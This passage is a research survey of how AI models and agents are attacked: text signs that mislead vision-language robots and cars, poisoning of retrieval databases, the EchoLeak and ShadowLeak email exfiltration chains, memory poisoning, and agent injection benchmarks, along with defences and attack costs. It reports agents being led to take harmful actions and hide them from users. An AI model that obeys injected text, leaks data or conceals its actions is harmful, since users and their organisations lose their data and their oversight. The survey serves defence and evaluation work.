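Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Such a model can treat words in a scene as instructions, so an attacker can carry out an indirect prompt injection with a printed sign. The words only have to be legible, so the attack doesn't depend on fine detail that a printer or camera might lose. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text in images lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26%. Text added by computer had a similar effect to real handwriting.

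Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. The attacker could query the model and knew its standing instructions, but could not touch the victim vehicle or its software. The figures are the share of photographs for which the model decided to drive on:

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the path |
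|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that the vehicle might hit something, then cited the sign as evidence that proceeding was safe.

The choice of words on a sign mattered more than colours and other visual details. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words and an optimised appearance succeeded 6.3% of the time. Signs with better words in a plain style succeeded 25.5% of the time, and optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%. Signs designed for a single view worked 84.4% of the time on that view but 48.4% on new ones, while signs designed for several views stayed at about 71%. Averaging over views when designing a sign therefore helps with words as well as patterns.

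In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put 20 different paper notes with unoptimised text on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables, and gave photographs of the table to three models. The attacker's outcome was the choice of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% of trials, of GPT-4o in 27.0%, and of Qwen3-VL-32B in only 5.0%. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes presented as coming from an operator or a safety system worked 57–80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the user's command.

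The study ran 5,670 trials, but it repeated each combination of note, command and layout ten times at temperature zero, so far fewer of them were independent. No robot moved, and all three models are now well behind the newest ones. Some evidence also suggests that text in an image is a weaker attack than typed text on certain models. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found typed attacks about five times as effective as image attacks on GPT-4o and twice as effective on Claude, but about equally effective on Qwen3-VL and Mistral.

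Detecting and masking all text in the photographs stopped every attack by Samarakoon and colleagues. But masking would also prevent robots from reading medicine labels and cars from reading road signs they must obey. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) found that an unprotected driving model, shown edited street photographs, turned right because of an advertisement and drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign. Masking the text would have prevented only the first mistake. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the success rate of attacks using paper notes to 0.3% on Gemini but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o.

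An attacker may also aim to delay a system. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long.

### What physical access demands

MITRE lists physical environment access as one kind of access, but it covers attackers with quite different constraints:

| Attacker | Precision | Persistence | Proximity | Exposure |
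|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets pixel values | Exact | One input | None | Account or system logs |
| Puts stickers on a sign | Limited by printer and camera | Must work throughout the approach | Must touch the sign | Visible to everyone who passes |
| Displays written words | Legible is enough | Must be in view when the model decides | Anywhere in the camera's view | Readable by bystanders |
| Puts a sticker on the lens | Blurred by the lens | Until someone removes it | Must touch each camera | Mainly the owner |

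The last row comes from *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), in which a sticker on the camera lens alters the view of every object, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the objects themselves. The sticker affects only the car it is attached to, whereas an altered sign is visible to every passing car.

Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti, which restricted where they could put the pattern but made it less suspicious. Burbano and colleagues suggest a removable display, so the attacker can delete the message afterwards. They also found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English worked in the examples they tried. Using these languages would make the attack harder for some bystanders to notice.

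The difference between digital and physical attacks is better described as a set of constraints than as a two-way distinction. A threat model for a road sign should state who can touch the sign, how long the alteration has to stay up, from what distances it has to work, and who might notice it.

A laboratory success rate predicts the success rate in deployment only if the model and the rest of the system stay much the same. The rooftop results show that the laboratory rate can be too high or too low. It also matters whether the rate is per photograph or per encounter. If a sign makes a robot drive on in 90% of photographs, and a collision requires ten such decisions in a row, the chance of a collision is about 35% if the decisions are independent. If one wrong decision is enough, a collision is almost certain over ten photographs.

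## Poisoned documents and emails in a language model's context

An attacker can get text to a model through a printed sign, but an email, web page or shared document is usually easier because the attacker can write it from anywhere. The application then adds the attacker's text to the model's context, which is all the input the model processes before it writes an answer.

The context of an office assistant is a sequence of segments,

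$$c = (s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n).$$

Here $s_1$ might hold the developer's instructions and $s_2$ the user's request, while later segments hold retrieved documents, the results of tool calls, and notes the assistant saved in earlier conversations. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes one or a few of these segments and other people write the rest. NIST's taxonomy calls this resource control, but a threat model also has to answer several questions about the segments:

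- How likely is the application to put them in the context?
- How many are there, how long are they, and where in the sequence do they come?
- Does the attacker know what the user will ask?
- Does the attacker see what the model does in response?
- How many attempts does the attacker get?
- Which tools can the model call?

The damage a poisoned document or email can do depends largely on the tools the model can use. A model that only answers questions can mislead its user, but one that can open files or make payments may do harm before anyone checks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools to models through a single standard, the Model Context Protocol.

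### Retrieved first, then believed

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program called a retriever searches a database for texts relevant to the user's question. It scores each text by its similarity to the question and passes the $k$ highest-scoring ones to the model. Retrieval poisoning means adding texts to that database to change the model's answers.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer to it. Each planted text has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the top $k$, and the model must give the wrong answer after reading it. For a single planted text,

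$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

The attacker could neither read the database nor query the model. In the stricter version of the test, they had no access to the retriever either. Each planted text combined a part that resembled the question with about 30 words supporting the wrong answer. Zou and colleagues planted five such texts for each of 100 questions per database, and the retriever passed on the top five. These are the results with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023:

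| Database | Clean texts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

The text had to both reach the model and lead it to the wrong answer. On Natural Questions, texts that only repeated the question always reached the model but produced the wrong answer 3% of the time. Strings optimised to steer a model, without accounting for the retriever, never reached it and produced the wrong answer 2% of the time. The false passages without the part resembling the question reached the model about half the time and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time.

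The success rates are slightly too high, because a program counted any answer that contained the attacker's words as a success. When people checked GPT-4's answers, its rate fell from 97% to 92%. One wrongly counted answer said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber.

### Why the share of the database is the wrong measure

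Suppose a database holds a million texts, the retriever passes on the top three, and a user asks when a small museum opens.

| Text | Similarity to the question | Reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text about the opening hours | 0.91 | Yes |
| The museum's own page | 0.84 | Yes |
| A travel guide | 0.77 | Yes |
| An old news article about the museum | 0.70 | No |

The attacker wrote 0.0001% of the database but a third of what the model reads about the museum. If they had instead added 100,000 texts about football, they would control about 9% of the database but none of what the model reads about the museum. Adding ten million clean texts about other subjects would not reduce the attacker's share of the model's context. Adding clean texts about the museum's opening hours might, since they would compete for the three places in the context.

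Zou and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they repeated the attack on a Wikipedia database of 21,015,324 texts, nearly eight times as large as their first, the success rate on the same questions fell only from 97% to 95%.

The number of planted texts among the top five mattered much more. On Natural Questions, the attack worked 48% of the time with one planted text in the top five, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. In the main experiment, about 96% of the retrieved texts were planted. The 97% success rate therefore mostly reflects how a model answers when it has almost nothing else to read, so it is not surprising that the rate was high.

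### One text instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider it unrealistic for an attacker to plant five texts per question. Most of the 50 ordinary questions they checked had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five, so five planted texts easily displace the rest. When they limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, its success rate was 52–83% across four OpenAI models and three databases.

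The CorruptRAG attack uses one poisoned text and succeeded 84–98% of the time. The text presents the correct answer as outdated, which discredits the clean texts beside it. Passing 30 texts to the model instead of five barely reduced the success rate. A defence that added more correct information to the context cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

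This attacker has to know the correct answer, which is easy for public facts and harder for a company's internal ones. But the attacker doesn't need access to the target to test drafts. *ToxicRAG* (2026), another single-document attack, tries each draft on a stand-in model and revises it if the stand-in doesn't give the wrong answer.

An attacker who needs fewer texts can also get them into the database more easily. Zou and colleagues suggest editing Wikipedia. If each well-timed edit has the 6.5% chance given earlier of getting into a snapshot, an attacker needs about 77 edits on average to get five texts in, and about 15 to get one in. An application that searches the live web is easier to attack, since the text only has to be online when the application fetches the page.

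### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report that the attacker needed no account in the victim's organisation and could not query Copilot. With one email, the attacker could reach confidential material in any message or file that Copilot could retrieve for the victim.

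For the data to leave the company, seven things had to happen:

1. The mail system delivered the email, which contained only text and no malware.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed them, because they read like a normal request to the human recipient.
4. The model followed the instructions and put sensitive details into a web address in its answer.
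5. A filter that removes outside links did not recognise the format of this one.
6. The employee's software treated the address as an image and loaded it automatically.
7. The request passed through a Microsoft service on the list of approved sites, so the browser's rules allowed it.

The employee didn't need to click anything because the loading was automatic. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw in which a phishing email led Copilot to collect data from the inbox and put it in a link. The user still had to click that link for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

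Although the attack was called "zero-click", the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The attacker couldn't choose the question, but could wait for one and could email many employees at once.

This version of the attack needed all seven conditions to hold. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming outside content, and customers reportedly can keep outside messages out of its context in some situations. Keeping them out blocks the second condition and so stops many other attacks, but Copilot then can't use a supplier's email to answer a question about that supplier.

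*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, but both agreed that an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions could make the tool look for private data in the inbox and send it to the attacker's site. The data was sent from the research service rather than the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own machines might not detect it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

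### Notes that outlast the email

Some assistants save notes about a user and load them into later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the assistant to save text the attacker chose. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could make ChatGPT store false memories, which then affected later conversations.

An ordinary injection works only when the application retrieves the attacker's document, but if an assistant with memory loads all its saved notes into every conversation, a poisoned note is always in the context. Each conversation gives the attacker another attempt, so a note that affects only 1% of conversations would still affect about three in 300. Deleting the original email doesn't remove the note, which the user has to find and delete separately. A developer could ask the user to approve each new note, but if the requests are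 frequent, users may start to approve them without reading.

### Benchmarks for agents

An agent is a model that calls tools over several steps to complete a task. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test of prompt injection against agents, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. In one kind of case, the user asks for a summary of unread emails, and one email contains instructions to send calendar entries to an outsider. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark places the attacker's text inside realistic content like an email body, then uses a program to check whether the agent took actions such as sending a message or moving money.

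AgentDojo describes its original attacks as relatively simple. It also suggests making attacks more realistic by limiting the length or format of the attacker's text, since someone who can write only a short product review has less control than someone who can write a whole web page.

Competitions allow people to invent new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attempt usually had to make the agent both take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, so the rates would be higher without the requirement to hide it.

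Participants knew much more than the sender of an email normally would:

| | *PoisonedRAG* | EchoLeak | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the model | Depends on similarity to the question | Depends on what the employee asks | Certain |
| Segments | Five per question | One email | Part of one document, email or page |
| Knowledge of the request | Exact wording | None | The whole conversation so far |
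| Sight of the result | None | Only data that arrives | The agent's response |
| Attempts | One set of texts | One per delivered email | As many as participants had time for |
| What the model can do | Answer | Search email and files, and write links | Varies by scenario |

Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That description seems right for the attacker's position but not for the attacker's skill, because the averages include failed experiments and attempts by beginners. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), over about 12,000 attempts, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

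An attacker who can't see the target's responses can test attacks on another model, but they may not work on the target. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker may not need to write a new text for each target.

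### One attempt and many

Developers publish the results of their models' safety tests in system cards, and some now report how often attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts. The figures below are from Anthropic's cards, as reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

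| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |

The tests differ, so only the last two rows can be used to compare models. On that newer benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts against Opus 4.5 were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would have led to a success within 100 attempts about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so here too the single-attempt rate doesn't predict the rate over many attempts.

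OpenAI tests its models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by an automated attacker succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time, and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

A provider can ban an account that keeps sending attacks, but someone who plants an indirect injection in a web page needs no account and gets an attempt each time an agent reads the page. At a success rate of 0.2% per reading, an injection in a page read by 10,000 agents would succeed about 20 times on average. The 0.2% is an average over different attacks, so most injections would probably succeed less often than this and a few much more often.

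### Attackers who adapt

The newer benchmark uses 1,130 existing attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. It replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly saturated. A fixed set measures how well a model resists known attacks, but a determined attacker would write new ones when those failed. Developers may also have trained on similar attacks, since Dziemian and colleagues gave each company involved in their competition the attacks on its own models to help improve them.

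Results for coding agents may illustrate the difference. VentureBeat reports that injections against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. It later reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks. A stronger attacker seems a more likely explanation than a weaker model. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, described earlier, also support this explanation.

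Anthropic's most impressive result is for browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, up to about 2.3% of situations could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose situations at random, so the result is better evidence about the attackers Anthropic tested than about future ones.

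How well an attacker can adapt depends on their access to the target assistant. Anyone can buy a subscription to a public assistant and test an email on their own inbox before sending it to a victim. An attacker usually can't do this with a company's private assistant, so an evaluation that lets the attacker see every response may overstate the danger to such a system.

### Separating data from instructions

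One defence is to mark which segments are data. Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around outside content and telling the model never to follow instructions inside them. Microsoft uses a similar technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such marks reduce what an attacker gains from a segment only if the model treats the marked text as data.

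Some legitimate tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a setup guide for a program the user wants installed. For this reason, AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes, includes helpful instructions from third parties. A model that ignores every instruction outside the user's message would be safer in AgentDyn but fail some of its tasks.

Separating data from instructions doesn't prevent retrieval poisoning either, because a false statement about opening hours contains no instruction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a defence that warns the model about injected instructions. It cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 78% to 63%, but one version of CorruptRAG still succeeded 94% of the time. A language model they used to detect attacks caught 95% of the injections but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and it wrongly flagged 20%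 of clean inputs in the CorruptRAG test.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A developer can instead assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they achieve. One method is to have a second model, a guard, check each tool call before the agent makes it. However, the guard can also block legitimate calls. If it wrongly blocks 1% of them, about 18% of legitimate tasks that need 20 calls will have at least one call blocked. *StepGuard* therefore measures both how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

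Detection-based safeguards slow attackers down more than they stop them. Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of the adaptive coding attack on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% per attempt. When attackers had 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, the safeguards reduced the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Fixed rules can work better for the actions they cover. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit an agent's abilities and prevent untrusted text from deciding which steps the agent takes. For example, an agent could choose its tools based only on the user's request, before reading any documents. This works for a request to summarise five reports, but not for a request to read an email and follow its instructions.

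Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control, a method that tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. For example, an assistant that has read an outside email might need the user's approval before sending anything out of the company. Such a rule would interrupt users more often, especially those who deal with customers all day. It would have stopped EchoLeak even if the model had followed the email's instructions, provided that it covered automatically loaded images as well as messages. It wouldn't have stopped the same email from making Copilot give the employee a wrong answer.

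## What attacks cost, from practitioner surveys to a phishing detector

Researchers usually express an attacker's limits in queries, documents or pixel values. A real attacker also needs access to the system and has to decide whether the attack is worth the money and time. Surveys of practitioners provide some evidence about access, and a few studies of deployed systems provide some evidence about cost.

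### What outsiders can reach

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, mostly in Europe and North America. They recruited participants through social media, direct messages and online communities, and didn't pay them. They asked 43 questions, including whether people outside the company could access the training data, the model and its outputs.

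| Can outsiders... | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| reach the training data? | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| reach the model itself? | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| submit queries? | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| see the outputs? | 49.1% | 37.0% |

(Some participants skipped questions, so the rows don't add up to 100%.)

Many attacks need two kinds of access. A backdoor usually needs both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, and only 4.7% of participants left both open. White-box evasion was possible in 4.1% of cases and black-box evasion in 34.6%.

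Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers assume attackers can alter too much of the training data. In an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, the attacks in 13 altered 10–30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. They compared these figures with the share of training data that companies take from public sources. About 30% of survey participants used no public data, and 20% used some, but for less than 10% of their training data. At most 11% took 10–30% of their training data from public sources, and at most 30% took more.

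This comparison is a little unfair to the poisoning papers, because an attack that needs 10% of the data also works where 60% is open to the attacker. By that reasoning, up to 41% of participants had enough public data for such an attack. The more serious problem with the comparison is that an attacker can alter only some public data. A company may take half its training data from the web, but one outsider can rewrite only a tiny part of the web. The papers' assumptions are therefore probably even more generous to the attacker than the survey suggests.

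The findings on queries have a similar problem. About 36% of participants allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, 13% set a higher limit, and 16% set no limit. The attacks in 25 of 40 model-stealing papers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. These attacks also work on systems without a limit, so the 13% understates how many systems they could target. Together, the answers imply that an attack that needs 100 queries is possible on about 29% of the systems, one that needs 1,000 on 24%, and one that needs 100,000 on 17%. Reducing the number of queries an attack needs from 100,000 to 100 would therefore raise the share of systems it works on by only about 12 percentage points. Grosse and colleagues also warn against relying on query limits in a security assessment, because owners can easily change them.

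The survey covered access, so it can't show how often anyone used that access for an attack. It also provides little information about language model services, because ChatGPT was only about half a year old at the time and the survey excluded people who worked only with such tools.

Two studies from the same period found some evidence of real attacks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found some cases of evasion and poisoning, though participants seemed to worry more about ordinary security problems such as botnets and access control. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* and found evidence of partly automated fraud against deployed systems.

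### Four layers at Facebook

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers study attacks that real attackers have little reason to use. The team, which included people from Meta and security companies, used its experience of deployed systems as evidence.

One of their cases is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers that a spammer has to get past. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, which is the task research papers usually study.

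A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked a post. Facebook may delete the post, ban the account, show a CAPTCHA or wait before acting, and its response to the same post may vary over time. An attacker who estimates gradients from queries needs many quick, consistent answers, so the first layer would probably stop this attack before many of the queries reached the content classifier.

### Pages that confused a phishing detector

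A phishing page imitates a well-known website to steal passwords or other data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a security company's detector that compares screenshots of web pages with the sites of known brands. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent the 9,174 it could not classify confidently to human analysts.

Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that could plausibly be adversarial examples. Most of the others simply differed from anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo. They then recorded what the 100 pages did to confuse the detector:

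| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped images | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several forms or images | 10 |
| Put patterns in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one method. Phishers have used several of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images. None of them requires a gradient, although Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't prove how any particular page was made.

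The sample also excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, because analysts saw only those it classified with low confidence. A skilled attacker who used gradients would aim to have a page confidently classified as harmless. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but it does less to show that sophisticated ones are absent.

Other searches also found few sophisticated attacks. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, but Apruzzese and colleagues got only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is still no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients to evade a network's intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

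A phishing page must fool a person as well as evade the detector. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people screenshots of real phishing pages that had evaded part of a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others as phishing. A phisher who removes the logo may therefore evade the detector but lose many victims.

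### The winner's 320 queries

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 competition in which teams altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got perfect scores, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they used: 320, 343, 608 and 9,982.

The winning team had two people and finished on day 42, the last day of the competition. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team sent thousands of queries, but these were probably automated and took little human effort.

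To compare these as costs, suppose that a query costs one cent and a day's work costs $200. (Both prices are invented.) If everyone had worked every day until they finished, the results would be:

| Place | Queries | Cost of queries | Person-days | Cost of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | $3.20 | 84 | $16,800 |
| 3rd | 608 | $6.08 | 12 | $2,400 |

The winner saved 288 queries at an extra labour cost of $14,400, which would make sense only if each query cost more than $50. A flagged query could cost that much if it got the attacker's account banned, but ordinary API prices are far lower. The labour figures are upper limits, because the winners deliberately waited to see how others were doing and can't have worked for all 42 days. Even so, ranking by query count alone is misleading.

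### How papers count cost

Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 27% didn't mention cost, while 57% tried to measure it in some way. According to their slides for a 2023 conference talk, only three papers gave a figure in dollars, and those figures covered only expenses.

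Papers mostly measured attacks by the number of queries and defences by lost performance. The slides say that no measurement included human effort, whereas the paper says only that researchers often overlook it. Either way, few papers report how long an attack took to develop. The recovery of OpenAI models' last layers and the purchase of lapsed domains, both described earlier, are unusual because their prices were reported.

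Of the 88 papers, 63% used image data and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, where attackers have an obvious motive. Only 20% experimented on real systems.

### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money should go ahead when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

$$pG > M + L + K + qF.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the attack succeeds and $G$ is the gain if it does. $M$ is money spent on things such as accounts and web hosting, $L$ is labour, $K$ is computing, $q$ is the chance of getting caught, and $F$ is the penalty.

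Suppose a phisher can either crop a logo or build a tool that uses gradients to alter it. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Cropping | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | 90% |
| Expected gain, if success is worth $1,000 | $300 | $900 |
| Hosting | $40 | $40 |
| Labour per page | $60 | $60 |
| Computing per page | $0 | $50 |
| Expected penalty (1% chance of losing $5,000) | $50 | $50 |
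| Profit per page | $150 | $700 |
| Labour to build the tool | $0 | $4,000 |

For a single page, cropping earns $150 and the gradient method loses $3,300. The gradient method earns $550 more than cropping on each page after that, so it is the better choice from the eighth page on, provided the tool keeps working. If the company retrains its detector every week and the phisher makes five pages a week, the tool never pays for itself.

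In this example, the attacker's profit also depends on how victims react, not just on the detector. If cropping makes half of the victims suspicious, the expected gain falls from $300 to $150, and the profit disappears.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said that the expensive part of an adversarial example is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark, not the optimisation. Extra computing may not help much. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that testing more candidate changes at each step made an attack more successful, but with diminishing returns.

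A budget of documents can be converted to money in the same way as a budget of queries. By the earlier estimate, an attacker would have to check about 190,000 pages and post 6,500 comments to get 250 comments into a training corpus. At made-up prices of one cent per page and five cents per comment, this costs $1,900 plus $325, or about $9 per document in the corpus. If the developer's filters let through only half as many, the price per document would double.

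A defence is worth buying if it costs less than the damage it prevents, and that damage can exceed the attacker's gain. A thief might sell a stolen password for $10 and leave the company with a clean-up bill of thousands, so even a barely profitable attack can be worth stopping.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for cheaper defences outside the model. It also reviews attacks that others had called "real-world", many from MITRE's catalogue. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who would want to do the same for gain.

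### Costs inside a model's training

A developer can also use cost to decide which attacks a model should resist. In 2021, Yizheng Chen and colleagues proposed this for tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees and are common in security products. They pointed out that an $L_p$ norm treats changes to different features as equally hard, while a real attacker finds some much harder than others. A spammer can easily add links to a post but can't easily make a new account look ten years old. The difficulty also depends on the direction of the change.

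In a simple version of this idea, the cost of changing an input by $\delta$ is

$$c(\delta) = \sum_i c_i(\delta_i),$$

where each feature $i$ has its own cost function $c_i$, which can differ for increases and decreases. Chen and colleagues had people with knowledge of the application rate how costly each change was, and trained the trees to resist the cheap ones. On a Twitter spam detector, this raised the attacker's cost to 10.6 times that of a baseline model. It was also more accurate than training against an $L_\infty$ limit. The costs were relative ratings rather than prices, so the result doesn't mean that a $100 attack would now cost $1,060.

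FRAME, a 2025 method by Avishag Shapira and colleagues, assesses the risk to a whole system. It scores possible attacks based on how the system is deployed, what each attack requires and the results of earlier research. A language model adapts the assessment to the system, so the owner doesn't need to be an expert in attacks on machine learning. Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six applications and found that its assessments agreed well with experts'.

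Such a ranking can help a company decide what to fix first, but it depends on published research. If most papers study attacks on image classifiers, there is much less evidence for scoring an attack on a fraud detector. Agreement with experts is also a limited test of the ranking, because the experts have read the same papers.

### The case for assuming the worst

A low estimate of risk today may not hold. In the invented phishing example, the gradient method was unattractive only because someone had to build the tool. Once one person publishes it, other attackers can use it without building their own. *Raze to the ground* (2023) presents an automated attack that changes a phishing page's code without affecting how the page looks or works. It defeated the best research detectors with 30 queries, apparently per page. The winning team in the competition needed about 32 per page and a lot of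 manual work, though against different detectors.

Attackers also differ. Most phishers may prefer to blur a logo, but a defence that stops only those phishers leaves the company open to the few who are more capable. An attack's difficulty for the average attacker matters less than its difficulty for the best-placed attacker with a reason to try, such as an employee who already has access.

Relying on secrecy is risky too. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Machine learning systems often have no equivalent of a key, and many companies build on models that anyone can download. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker may be able to study a model similar to the target. Limited knowledge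 may also hinder attackers less than it seems to. Apruzzese and colleagues cite Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal, who found that the gap in accuracy between white-box and black-box attacks was much smaller than earlier estimates.

The strongest reason is that past defences have often failed. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that people regularly break defences soon after they are published, and compares this with cryptography in the 1990s. The language model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, described earlier, are a recent example. A defence that withstands a strong attacker should also withstand a weaker one with the same kinds of access, but success against a weak attacker is no evidence that a defence would withstand a strong one.

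The two sides disagree less than the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should test defences against attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to treating every attack that works in such a test as a priority for companies. Their objection seems right, because a worst-case test shows whether a defence can fail, and a company with a limited budget also needs to know how likely the failure is.

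### Whether language models make attackers' labour cheaper

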